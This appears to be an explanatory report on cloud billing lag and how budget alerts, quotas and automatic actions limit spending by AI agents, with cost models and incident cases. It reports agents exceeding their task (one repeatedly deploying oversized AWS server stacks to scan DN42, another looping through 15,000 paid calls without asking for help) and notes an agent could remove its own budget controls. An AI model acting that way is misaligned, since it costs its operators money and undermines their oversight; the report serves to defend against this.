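# Real-time spending limits and daily billing alerts for AI agents that can create cloud resources

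## How an agent spends money in a cloud and when the bill shows it

Real-time spending limits and billing alerts are controls on what software spends in a cloud, meaning the computers, storage and services that a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure rents out over the internet. A spending limit blocks further use once spending reaches a ceiling. A billing alert sends someone a message when recorded or forecast cost passes a threshold, but doesn't block further use. For most of the cloud's history, people decided what an account rented, either directly or through scripts they wrote. An AI agent is software driven by a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as cloud commands, without approval of each one. It can rent the same things in seconds, but their cost may take up to a day to appear in the customer's billing data, a delay called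 the billing lag.

### From a command to a running server

An agent accesses a cloud account with credentials, as any other program does. These may be a long-term access key, which works much like a username and password, or temporary credentials that expire. AWS's *How IAM works* describes how Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS system that controls who may do what, handles a request. IAM first matches the credentials to an identity in the account, then checks the request against the policies that apply to that identity. By default, it denies any request that no policy allows, and one explicit denial overrides any number of permissions. The root user, the identity used to open the account, is exempt from the default denial and has what AWS (2025) calls full access.

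The holder of a credential can do whatever the policies behind it allow. With broad permissions, the holder can launch servers, change other users' access and delete stored data. An agent may act through a user or role that its owner already had. In December 2026 AWS announced IAM for Agents, which, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials.

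If an agent testing how a website handles heavy traffic decides it needs a large server, it sends AWS the RunInstances command with the machine type and the number wanted. IAM, the AWS permission system, evaluates the action, the identity, the resource and circumstances such as the time and the sender's IP address, but not the price. A policy that lets the agent start one server of a given type will also let it start a fiftieth.

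A separate check, the quota, limits the quantity of resources an account can use. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains that every account starts with default quotas in each region (a geographic group of data centres) for EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers. For ordinary servers, the quota counts virtual processors, and a launch that would exceed it fails.

If the launch succeeds, AWS takes a short time to prepare the machine and does not charge for that time. It starts charging when the server enters the state that AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* calls "running". It charges by the second, with a one-minute minimum, even if the server is idle. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 per second billing* (2017) introduced this for Linux servers and disks, so coarse metering does not explain why bills are late.

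### Which record exists when

An agent's command leaves a series of records, and the early ones don't include a price. AWS says that CloudTrail, the activity log of an AWS account, records each command's sender, parameters and response. EventBridge, which passes such events to other programs, receives them sooner, according to Varughese's AWS exam guide. Charges first appear in the Cost and Usage Report, where AWS lists estimated charges by product and type of use, and in Cost Explorer, where customers view their spending. Cost Explorer has a delay, which AWS gives in its guide to anomaly detection. The invoice comes last, and AWS says a line in the report becomes final when it has an invoice number.

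| Time after the command | Record | Price on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Event in EventBridge | None | Varughese |
| About 5 minutes | Entry in CloudTrail | None | AWS |
| Hours, at best | Line in the Cost and Usage Report, with up to three updates a day | Estimate | AWS |
| Up to 24 hours | Cost Explorer | Estimate | AWS |
| After the end of the month | Invoice, and report lines with an invoice number | Final, apart from later credits, refunds and support fees | AWS |

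Some of these delays can be longer than the figures suggest. An answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum, quotes documentation that gives five minutes as CloudTrail's average delivery time, with no guarantee, because the service delivers events in batches. Cost Explorer can break spending down by the hour, but AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* says only that the data is refreshed "at least once per day".

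The activity log is also an incomplete guide to spending. Its free history covers commands that create, change or delete resources. It leaves out high-volume operations, such as each run of a small program on Lambda (an AWS service that runs code on demand), unless the customer turns on logging for them and pays for it. The log also records when a server starts, but doesn't add an entry for each hour it stays on. To calculate a burn rate, the money spent per hour at a given moment, the customer has to combine the log with a price list and a count of what is still running.

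InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* points out that a team with alerts on provisioning (the creation of resources that may keep costing money) can catch a runaway agent as it acts, whereas a team with alerts on spending finds out about a day later.

### Three kinds of charge

What a control has to do once it detects a problem depends on how the charge arises.

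**Charges per call.** An agent's per-call charges typically come from a language model that it calls over the network. Providers commonly charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, with separate prices for input and output. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Ergo, a model Amazon introduced in December 2026, costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. He also explains that agents make such bills hard to predict because an agent can issue hundreds of its own instructions during one task, whereas a chatbot waits for the user's next question. In a hypothetical task of 300 calls to Ergo, each with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, each call costs 2.3 cents and the task costs $6.90. No single call looks alarming, even when an agent is stuck in a loop and keeps repeating it. The spending stops when the calls stop, so the natural way to limit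 it is to check the budget before each call and refuse the call once the budget has run out.

**Charges per hour until removal.** Servers, databases and load balancers (which spread traffic across several servers) cost money for as long as they exist or run, even after the agent is shut down. When a customer stops a server, AWS stops charging for the server itself but keeps charging for its network disks and any fixed internet addresses. By default, deleting the server removes its main disk but keeps its other network disks, which continue to cost money. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* (2026), a post by a vendor of cloud-management software, says that AWS's price changes that December did not affect charges for public addresses, disks without a server and existing disk snapshots. It quotes one disk price of $0.08 per gigabyte per month. At that price, 500 gigabytes of disk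 space that an agent created and forgot would cost $40 a month until someone deleted it.

To limit hourly charges, a system therefore has to block new resources and also find and remove existing ones. Stopping a server erases any data on its temporary local disks, and deleting it also destroys its main disk by default, so someone has to decide beforehand which machines an automatic rule may stop or delete.

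A customer can commit in advance to pay for capacity over a fixed term in return for a lower price or a guaranteed supply. AWS's version for servers, the Reserved Instance, keeps costing money until its term ends, even if the customer deletes every server it applied to. AWS's *Billing details* lists upfront fees under a separate bill type, "Purchase", apart from the month's usage. Domain names are a smaller commitment of the same kind, since registrars sell them by the year. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) reports from an interview with a vendor that demand for AI is pushing customers into multiyear commitments for graphics processors. One approved command can then commit a customer to years of spending. An alert the next morning won't recover that money, and neither will switching off the server, although a refund might. The control therefore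 belongs before the purchase, where the owner can withhold the agent's permission to buy or require a person's approval.

### Why the bill comes late

A meter measures a quantity, such as 3,600 seconds of a certain server. Turning quantities into a bill takes several more steps, some of which depend on information that does not exist yet.

The quantities come from many separate services. AWS warns that these services supply their billing information at different times, so the total for a given hour can keep changing after it first appears. The price may also depend on earlier use. The disk in Control Cloud's example costs $0.08 per gigabyte for the first 500 gigabytes and $0.06 beyond that, so pricing one more gigabyte requires a count of the gigabytes before it. Discounts under the customer's contract are then subtracted. Certain support fees depend on the month's final usage charges, and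 AWS adds them on the sixth or seventh of the next month. Credits and refunds can arrive even later. In *AWS costs don't match at the end of a month*, a support note for a cost-management product, Broadcom tells customers that AWS may adjust the cost of a past day or week until it issues the final invoice.

This explains why an exact bill takes a month better than it explains why a first estimate takes a day. Multiplying the list price by running time would give a rough figure almost at once. That figure would usually be too high because it leaves out discounts, but it would be good enough for stopping a runaway agent. AWS has begun to offer faster figures for AI model spending. Its Bedrock Gateway, which sits between a company's software and the AI models on AWS's Bedrock service, lets companies follow that spending within minutes, as Goldstuck reports. The gateway was in gated preview when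 it was announced in December 2026, according to CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026), so most customers could not yet use it. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect and former AWS employee quoted by InfoQ, wants AWS to make all billing at least "semi realtime".

When people provisioned cloud resources by hand, the billing lag was mostly a nuisance. Someone who picked the wrong server usually picked only one, so a day's delay cost a day's rent on one machine. Finance departments worked with monthly budgets, so day-old figures were recent enough. InfoQ describes the existing guardrails as built for mistakes at human speed. TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026) quotes Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, as saying in a December 2026 conference speech that agents bring "traffic patterns and loads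 that our existing systems were never built for". He was talking about AWS's services in general, not about billing.

Cloud spending could go unnoticed even before agents. According to AWS's CloudTrail FAQ, when a developer's change sends a script into a repeating loop, often nobody notices until the month-end bill. Unlike a script, which creates what its author specified, an agent also chooses the size and number of servers, and it can retry a failed plan in a new form without asking. One operator, whose agent set out to scan a hobbyist network called DN42, learned of the $6,531.30 cost a day later from the charge to a payment card.

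### Being told and being stopped

Faster data would help only if something acted on it. In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, contrasts a soft cap, which sends a warning email after a certain sum, with a hard cap, which cuts the service off and returns errors. In his example, the email arrives at midnight, and by the time the owner reads it in the morning, the service has spent several hundred or several thousand dollars more. With an alert, spending continues through the billing lag and then until a person reads the message, works out the cause and shuts the right thing down.

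Some controls that stop spending are slower than others, depending on the signal they use. A quota acts on the request itself, so it blocks a server before it is created. An automatic action on an AWS budget can also stop spending, but it relies on delayed billing data and so, as InfoQ notes, fires after the money has been spent. An alert on the activity log arrives within minutes, but whoever receives it has to stop the spending.

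Controls that enforce a limit also differ in what they stop. A quota blocks new servers once the limit is reached, but existing ones keep running at full price until someone removes them. The monthly spend limit that AWS announced in September 2026 pauses the whole project for the rest of the month, although AWS was then releasing it to a limited number of customers.

Such a pause makes companies hesitate because they do not want their applications to fail in front of customers when a budget runs out. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, and he wants hard caps to be the default, with a clear checkbox to opt out for anyone who would rather take the risk. This seems right for a personal project or an agent's test environment, where an outage does little harm. But a shop that takes orders around the clock could lose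 more from a day offline than from the overspending. The conflict is much smaller if the agent and the shop do not share an account. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent workload, where an owner can severely restrict the agent without interrupting the shop's orders.

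## How delay turns a fault into a loss

What a runaway agent costs depends on how fast it spends and how long the spending goes on. The money spent between the start of a fault and the moment charges stop is the exposure. When the burn rate stays the same throughout, the calculation is a single multiplication:

E = r × T

When the burn rate is constant, the exposure E, in dollars, is the burn rate r, in dollars per hour, multiplied by the time to stop T, in hours. If an agent mistakenly starts servers that cost $10 an hour and they run for a day, the exposure is $240. When the burn rate changes, the exposure is the integral of r(t) from 0 to T, which adds up the costs of many short intervals. Permissions and quotas limit the burn rate, while alerts and automatic shutdowns shorten the time to stop.

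### Where the time goes

The time to stop has four parts: the delay before data about the fault exists, the wait until a control next checks that data, the time a person takes to respond, and the time the stop takes to work.

The data delay is up to 24 hours for a control that reads Cost Explorer, but only about five minutes for one that reads CloudTrail.

AWS Budgets, which compares an account's costs with limits set by its owner, then has to check the billing data, and it does so at intervals. According to AWS documentation quoted in *AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026), a post by Waxell, which sells software for controlling agents, updates typically come "8–12 hours after the previous update". A cost that reaches the billing data just after an update can therefore wait 12 hours for the next one, and the average wait for costs that arrive at random times is four to six hours.

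The longest part of the delay can be the time a person takes to notice the problem. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, that got into a loop and kept reviewing the same data on a computer he could reach only remotely. OpenAI charged him $5 each time his credit ran out, more than 20 times on some days, so there was evidence early on, but he was travelling with a poor connection and wasn't checking. By the time he worked out what had happened, he had spent just under $500, and OpenAI gave him no refund. Big companies can be even slower. Amazon took five months to notice an overrun on a $1.8 million AI project, as Jacobs reports in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*.

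Finally, the stop has to take effect. For servers, that includes the time someone needs to find and remove them.

If a fault costs $100 an hour, the owner could lose $4,400 in the worst case, where the cost takes 24 hours to appear, the next budget check comes 12 hours later, and the owner sleeps through the alert for another 8 hours. An automatic shutdown tied to the same budget removes the 8-hour wait for the owner, but the loss is still $3,600. An alert based on the activity log goes out after about five minutes, but if the owner sleeps through it for 8 hours, the loss is about $800. If the log entry triggers the shutdown directly, the loss falls to about $8. Automation saves little when the data is a day old, so keeping the loss to a few dollars requires both recent data and a shutdown that doesn't wait for a person.

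A threshold also adds to the exposure, because no alert goes out until the recorded cost passes it. With a $1,000 threshold, the same fault runs for ten hours before it can trigger an alert.

### When each retry creates another copy

The multiplication above assumes a steady burn rate, which suits an agent that starts one oversized server and leaves it on. When an agent creates resources in a loop, the burn rate rises because each retry adds another copy while the earlier copies keep running.

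Suppose each copy costs c dollars an hour and the agent creates a new one every d hours, starting at once. After T hours it has made T/d copies (taking T as a whole number of intervals). The oldest copy has run for T hours and the newest for d hours, so the average copy has run for (T + d)/2 hours. The exposure is the hourly cost of a copy, times the number of copies, times their average running time:

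E = c × (T/d) × (T + d)/2

With a constant burn rate, doubling the time to stop doubles the loss. Here, doubling T nearly quadruples the loss once T is much longer than d, because the agent has made twice as many copies and the average copy has run for about twice as long. The growth ends when the account reaches a quota or the agent stops making copies. As Waxell notes, AWS limits how often an account can send launch requests, but that limit doesn't depend on the month's bill.

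### The DN42 scan

In May 2026 an agent made this kind of error on DN42, a network that volunteers run to practise the routing techniques of the real internet. Lan Tian (2026) gives the first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522, which introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent", asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could connect and "create an index of the network". It said its user had set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. DN42's members told it to follow the registration guide and closed the request.

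According to InfoQ, the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. To index the network, the agent planned a port scan, which probes each machine to find out what services it offers. It decided it needed five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps network connection, plus load balancers and Lambda functions. It wanted to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers, and people who discussed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

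The agent used CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds a group of resources, called a stack, from a template. It applied the template repeatedly, and each time AWS built another set of servers, load balancers and functions. Reapplying an unchanged template to an existing stack changes nothing, so the agent presumably requested a new stack each time.

About a day after the first request, the operator noticed several charges on a credit card and shut the agent down. Roughly an hour later, Waxell recounts, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30, with a request for donations in Ethereum. The operator later blamed the repeated deployments and said AWS had cut the charge by 71% to $1,894. The operator proposed restarting with a restricted AWS key and a lower scanning speed, and told the chat channel that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42's members banned the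 agent and made a rule that only real people can take part.

The evidence is thin in places. The amounts come from the operator, who was asking for money at the time. Waxell notes that the original request can only be read after signing in and that the public mailing-list archive doesn't contain the email. One member of the chat channel doubted that an agent had written the request and suspected a scam. The account is still detailed enough to check against AWS's prices.

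AWS's list price for an m8g.12xlarge is about $2.15 an hour in its Northern Virginia region, and prices elsewhere differ somewhat. Five of them cost $10.75 an hour, or $258 a day, which is 4% of the reported bill. Servers alone would account for the rest only if about 25 sets of five had run all day.

The sets did not all start at once, though. If the agent had created a new set every half hour for 24 hours, it would have ended with 48 sets, and the servers would have cost $6,321 by the formula above, close to the reported bill. Nobody has published the real timing, so the half-hour interval is only a guess that fits the total. It is still useful to compare with a steady spending rate of $272 an hour, the reported bill divided by 24.

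| Time to stop | Steady $272 an hour | New set of five servers every half hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $23 | $0.90 |
| 15 minutes | $68 | $2.69 |
| 1 hour | $272 | $16 |
| 12 hours | $3,266 | $1,613 |
| 24 hours | $6,531 | $6,321 |
| 48 hours | $13,063 | $25,026 |

Under either assumption, stopping the agent within 15 minutes would have saved about 99% of the money. But the growing fault is much harder to spot from its cost. After an hour it has cost $16, which could pass for ordinary use. The activity log shows a second identical deployment after half an hour and a third after an hour, which looks odd even when the cost is low.

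Blocking new servers does not stop the charges for those already running. In the half-hourly example, suppose that after 12 hours the owner had removed the agent's permission to create anything but left the 24 existing sets running. They would have kept costing $258 an hour, bringing the total after a full day to about $4,700. Removing the servers as well would have kept the total to about $1,600.

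Neither InfoQ nor Waxell gives an itemised bill or the number of copies, so the servers' share of the total is unknown. AWS also charges for data that leaves its network (egress), and one section of Lan Tian's post is titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". If traffic made up much of the bill, the agent needed fewer copies to reach it. The quota is also unexplained. Each set uses 240 virtual processors, so 48 sets would need a quota of 11,520, which is a lot for an account whose owner was surprised by a bill of a few thousand dollars. It is also unclear when anyone removed the servers, why AWS charged the card in the middle of the month, and why it forgave most of the bill.

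The largest gap in the evidence is whether the operator had set up AWS Budgets, anomaly detection or any other alert. Waxell found nothing public either way. InfoQ presents the incident as a case of billing data arriving too late, but faster data would have changed nothing if there was no alert. The case shows what a day without an effective control can cost, but the argument that billing alerts are too slow for agents has to rest on AWS's published update times.

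### The accounting agent

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consulting firm Mandiant, includes a case in which charges grew far faster. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software over a network), ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress.

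Churchill (2026), who runs a small company that operates its own agents, gives a fuller version in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, and attributes the details to the same report. A financial-services provider had set the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger, with permission to read and change internal billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, a damaged entry in a field that should have been empty. It called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying new corrections without asking for help, and each attempt triggered more paid calls. Help Net Security's shorter summary does not mention the null value or the tool, so this explanation of the cause rests on Churchill's retelling.

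The totals work out at about 250 calls a minute and $3.33 a call, or $833 a minute. The price per call is unusually high, about 145 times the 2.3 cents for the hypothetical call to Amazon's Ergo model in the previous section. Neither Churchill nor Help Net Security identifies the service that the agent was calling. Many agents send the history of the task with every request to the model, so each failed attempt makes the next request longer and more expensive. If this agent did that, it may help explain the high price, and spending per minute would have grown during the loop even if the number of calls per minute stayed the same.

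A control that would have contained the DN42 agent would not have been enough for the accounting agent, at $50,000 an hour. Stopping the accounting agent after 15 minutes would still have left a loss of $12,500, and stopping it after five minutes, about the time an entry takes to reach CloudTrail, would have left a loss of $4,167. Keeping the loss under $1,000 required stopping the agent within 72 seconds, or about 300 calls. A person could not reliably read a message, understand it and act in that time. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts further paid actions once cost, rate or repetition passes a limit, could have stopped the agent in time.

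Neither account explains what ended the loop, and a similar fault may not stop on its own before losses grow. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which thieves using stolen keys sustained an even higher rate of spending, running up nearly $1 million in under eight hours. At the accounting agent's rate, a loop that went unnoticed until the bill appeared a day later would cost $1.2 million.

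The $50,000 exposure covers only cloud charges, and neither account includes an estimate of the damage from the disrupted transactions. An agent that can change live records may need to be stopped well before its bill becomes a problem.

### When a daily alert is good enough

Fast controls take work to set up and can interrupt an agent that is working properly. They are unnecessary for many faults. The table below applies the steady-rate formula to the incidents above. For Albergotti's loop, it uses a day with 20 charges of $5. It also includes a single set of the five DN42 servers, to show what the agent's plan would have cost without the repeated deployments.

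| Fault | Burn rate per hour | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's looping agent | $4 | $0.35 | $1 | $100 | $200 |
| One set of DN42 servers | $10.75 | $0.90 | $2.69 | $258 | $516 |
| DN42 bill, averaged over a day | $272 | $23 | $68 | $6,531 | $13,063 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $4,167 | $12,500 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |

The 48-hour column is the right one for judging a daily alert. In the worst case described earlier, 44 hours passed between the start of the fault and the owner's response, and removing the servers takes a little longer. An owner who can afford to lose L dollars can therefore rely on a daily alert if the burn rate stays below L/48 dollars an hour and the alert's threshold is low enough not to add much to the loss.

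For someone who could bear a $100 loss, the limit is about $2 an hour, roughly the price of one m8g.12xlarge. A tolerance of $500 allows about $10 an hour, which nearly covers all five. The forgotten disk from the previous section, at $40 a month, costs less than $3 in two days, so a daily alert is more than fast enough for it. A daily message would have limited Albergotti's loss to $100 or $200 if he had read it. A company prepared to lose $10,000 could accept $208 an hour, which is still below the DN42 average. A daily alert would not be good enough for the accounting agent at any realistic tolerance.

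Between these extremes, responding within hours can save a lot of money. Rosada (2026), in *By the time the invoice arrives, it's too late*, describes thieves using two companies' stolen keys to run Google's Gemini models. One company lost half a million euros in three days, or nearly €7,000 an hour. The other already had monitoring from Rosada's firm, which sells it and says it stopped the misuse within hours. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the victims differ and the second result is the vendor's own claim. But at €7,000 an hour, a four-hour response would cost €28,000 and a 48-hour response would cost €336,000.

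The burn rate for the L/48 test is the highest the agent could reach, not its usual rate. The DN42 agent's plan was to spend $10.75 an hour, and an owner who had approved it might reasonably have thought a daily alert was enough. But if the account allowed all 240 servers in the half-hourly example, the agent could spend $516 an hour, or nearly $25,000 over two days.

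## Billing alerts and automatic budget actions

To get billing alerts, the owner of a cloud account creates a budget, which sets an amount of money, a period such as a month, and the charges to count. The owner then chooses one or more thresholds that trigger an alert, such as 80% of the budget. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all work this way, but they differ in how old the cost data is and who gets the alerts.

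### How a budget produces an alert

AWS says it refreshes the billing data used by AWS Budgets at least once a day and updates each budget up to three times a day. A budget can have up to five alerts. Each alert can go to up to ten email addresses and one topic in Simple Notification Service (SNS), which forwards messages to phones or other programs.

AWS sends each actual-cost alert only once per budget period. If ordinary spending has set off all of a monthly budget's alerts by the 20th, an agent that starts looping on the 22nd will not trigger another alert from that budget.

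Google Cloud groups resources into projects and charges them to a billing account. A budget can cover the whole billing account or only some of its projects or services. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* lists default thresholds of 50%, 90% and 100% of the budget. By default, the alert emails go to the billing account's administrators and users, who may be finance staff who don't know what the agent is doing. For a single-project budget, the project's owners can receive them too. Google Cloud says calculating actual spending typically takes up to 24 hours.

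Some of Google's budget settings can hide a runaway agent's spending. By default, Google subtracts discounts and credits before comparing costs with the budget, so an agent could use up $5,000 of promotional credit without triggering an email. An owner can also have Google set each month's budget to the previous month's spending. If an agent wastes $5,000 in May, the June budget rises by that amount, and the same waste in June looks normal.

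Azure is the slowest of the three. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets says that cost data typically arrives within 8–24 hours and that Azure checks budgets against it every 24 hours. An email normally follows within an hour of the check. If a cost takes 24 hours to arrive and just misses a check, the owner may not get the email until 49 hours after the agent spent the money. Microsoft also warns that budgets created with PowerShell, its scripting tool, don't send notifications, so a team that creates budgets by script should test that alerts arrive. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* says that Azure's cost figures exclude credits, so a credit can't hide spending there.

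| | AWS Budgets | Google Cloud Billing | Azure Cost Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of cost data | Refreshed at least once a day | Typically up to 24 hours | Typically 8–24 hours |
| Budget updates | Up to three a day, typically 8–12 hours apart | Several status messages a day to software; email when cost meets a threshold | One check every 24 hours; email normally within an hour |
| Longest wait, adding these delays | 36 hours | 24 hours, plus the wait for the next update | 49 hours |
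| Thresholds | Up to five alerts per budget | 50%, 90% and 100% by default | Up to five per budget |
| Forecast alerts | After about five weeks of usage data | For calendar periods, but not custom dates | Yes |
| Credits | Owner chooses whether to count them | Subtracted by default | Ignored |
| Recipients | Ten email addresses and one SNS topic per alert | Billing administrators and users by default | Up to five email addresses per budget |

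A forecast alert goes out when the provider predicts that the cost will pass the threshold by the end of the period. It uses the same delayed data as an alert on actual cost, but it can go out before the money is spent.

Suppose an account normally costs $50 a day and has a budget of $3,000 for a 30-day month. After ten days, an agent leaves servers running that cost another $240 a day. The actual cost reaches $3,000 nearly nine days later, after about $2,070 has been wasted on the servers. A forecast that extends the month's average daily spending would pass $3,000 less than three days after the servers start, with about $630 wasted. Billing lag adds to both the delays and the waste, and the providers' own forecasting methods may react faster or slower than this average.

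AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to forecast costs, so an account opened for an agent's two-week project never gets a forecast alert. This is a drawback of giving each agent workload its own account, although alerts on actual cost still work. The owner of a new Azure subscription may have to wait up to 48 hours before using budgets.

Budgets can also end too early. AWS lets an owner create a budget for the length of a project, but its alerts stop when it expires, even if the agent left a server running and charges continue. AWS recommends recurring budgets for this reason. Azure deletes expired budgets.

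### What an automatic action can do

A budget action is an automatic step, such as removing permissions or stopping servers, triggered by a budget threshold. AWS (2020) introduced these actions in October 2020, with up to ten for each of a budget's five thresholds. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes several options:

- AWS can attach an IAM policy to the agent's role that denies it permission to start more servers.
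- From an organisation's management account, AWS can apply a service control policy, which limits what anyone in another of the organisation's accounts may do.
- AWS can stop particular servers or databases in the budget's own account.

The owner can have AWS run a budget action automatically or only after a person approves it, but waiting for approval brings back the delay that the action was meant to remove.

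Budget actions that stop servers suit a known set of servers better than an agent that creates its own. The owner chooses the servers when setting up the action, so it won't stop any that a runaway agent creates later. A policy that blocks new servers avoids this problem but leaves existing ones running.

A budget action may not keep a server stopped, even if the owner listed it. Many applications use Auto Scaling, an AWS service that keeps a group of servers at a chosen size. If a budget action stops a server in the group, Auto Scaling restarts it or launches a replacement. AWS's remedy is a second action that removes permissions from the role the group uses to launch servers.

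An agent with full access to its account, like the one that scanned DN42, could detach the new IAM policy or delete the budget, but it could not remove a service control policy imposed from the management account. Both kinds of policy lapse when the next budget period starts. With a monthly budget, an agent still retrying on the last day can create servers again on the first, when the recorded cost resets to zero.

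Google's method requires more setup. The owner connects the budget to Pub/Sub, a service that passes messages between programs, and writes a small program that runs whenever a message arrives. In Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications*, the sample program reads the cost so far and the budget from the message. If the cost is higher than the budget, the program detaches the project from its billing account. Google then shuts down every service in the project, including free ones, until someone turns billing back on by hand.

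The samples need careful reading before use. The Python version starts in a simulation mode that logs "Billing disabled" but leaves billing on. The JavaScript version turns billing off immediately. Google tells readers to create a budget for a single project, but its setup script doesn't restrict the budget to one. The resulting budget counts spending across the whole billing account, so an agent's spending in one project could shut down another.

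Disabling billing is drastic because Google eventually deletes the project's resources. Google Cloud's *Control resource usage with notifications* offers a milder program that shuts down the project's servers without affecting its stored files.

An Azure budget can trigger an action group, which is a list of notifications and automatic steps, but it does not stop spending by itself. The owner can add scripts to the action group, and Microsoft's examples include shutting down servers, archiving data and deleting test resources. Only budgets on a subscription (roughly, an Azure account) or on a resource group within one can trigger action groups.

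### Budget Controls for AWS

AWS also publishes a free tool, Budget Controls for AWS, that combines alerts and actions for people new to the cloud. The owner enters a monthly budget and an email address. The tool sends an email at 80% of the budget and acts at 90%. In September 2024, it supported only EC2 servers. AWS later added support for some databases, machine-learning notebooks and search clusters.

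The tool gives each supported resource a tag that determines what happens at 90%. "Inform", the default, lists the resource in an email, "Stop" switches it off, and "Terminate" deletes it permanently. If an agent creates 50 servers overnight without setting the tag, the tool tags them all "Inform" and, at 90%, reports that they are in use. To get an automatic stop, the owner has to change the tags or make sure the agent applies "Stop" to everything it creates.

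Even with the right tags, the action comes late. Take a $500 budget and a fault that costs $100 an hour in an otherwise empty account:

1. After four hours, the real cost reaches $400, the threshold for the email.
2. Half an hour later, it reaches $450, the threshold for the action.
3. With a billing lag of 24 hours and another 12 hours until the next budget update, the action starts 40.5 hours after the fault.
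4. By then the fault has cost $4,050, about eight times the budget.

The email at 80% is unlikely to give a useful warning here. At $100 an hour, the cost grows by at least $800 between updates eight hours apart, so the reported cost will usually pass both thresholds in a single update, triggering the email and the shutdown at about the same time.

AWS describes the last 10% of the budget as a cushion for charges that continue after the action. In this example the cushion is $50, which over a 36-hour delay covers spending of about $1.39 an hour, less than the hourly price of one of the DN42 agent's servers.

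Google similarly advises setting the budget for its automatic shutdown below the money available. The gap has to be at least the highest burn rate multiplied by the longest delay. For the fault above, that is $3,600, so someone with only $500 can't set a budget low enough. Even a budget of zero would not help, because the program still has to wait for the first charges to appear in the billing data.

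The tool acts at most once a month unless the owner raises the budget, and it doesn't remove the agent's permission to create resources, so any servers the agent starts after the action keep running. The tool also works in only one region, although its budget counts costs across the whole account. If an agent's servers in Ireland use up the budget, the tool could stop servers in Virginia and leave the ones in Ireland running.

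### Charges that continue after the action

Automatic budget actions differ a lot in what they leave behind. None cancels the charges for usage the provider has measured but not yet billed, so the recorded cost can keep rising after everything has stopped.

| Action | What it stops | What can keep costing money |
|---|---|---|
| AWS policy that denies new servers | Further launches | Every server already running, and services that the policy doesn't mention |
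| AWS stop of chosen servers or databases | Charges for running those machines | Their storage, any machines not on the list, and Auto Scaling replacements |
| Budget Controls for AWS, "Stop" tag | Supported resources in one region | Storage, networking, unsupported services and other regions |
| Google program that disables billing | All services in the project | Other projects on the same billing account |
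| Google program that stops servers | The project's servers | Stored files and other services |
| Azure action group | Whatever the owner's script covers | Everything else |

Long-term commitments also continue after any of these actions.

If an owner combines a policy that denies new servers with a script that stops the existing ones, the policy has to take effect first. Otherwise the agent can replace servers while the script is still switching them off.

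### Amazon's unnoticed overruns

At a staff meeting in July 2026, which the Financial Times disclosed, Amazon's engineers described cost overruns. In the largest, Amazon had used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings in its online shop. The project failed after costing $1.8 million. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* (2026) puts the cost at 860% over budget, which implies a budget of roughly $190,000. The overspending went unnoticed for five months, so a billing alert would have been enough without a budget action.

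The engineers also described a project to build a financial auditing tool that ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs. Another project, meant to speed up deliveries, added $134,000, and Jacobs reports that it took more than two weeks to catch. The engineers called such errors "catastrophically expensive" and said that similar mistakes in ordinary software had been "trivially cheap".

Amazon replied that it was "experimenting, learning and improving how we use it". It objected to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples" and said they did not reflect how teams across the company use AI. Jacobs attributes the reply to an internal presentation, but PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* attributes it to a spokesperson. The sums are small for Amazon, which has revenue of about $181 billion a quarter and takes in $1.8 million in under 80 seconds.

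Slow billing data can't explain a five-month delay. If Amazon spent the $1.8 million evenly over five months, it spent about $12,000 a day and used up the project's budget in roughly 16 days. Even with a two-day billing lag, an alert at 100% of budget would have gone out when the project had cost about $216,000. Stopping then would have saved nearly $1.6 million.

The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* attributes the bill to the delay between misconfiguring a job and receiving the monthly invoice. But several invoices would have arrived over five months, so a monthly review of the bill should have caught the problem much earlier. The outlet also mentions retry loops as a cause of such bills, but it doesn't report that one caused this bill.

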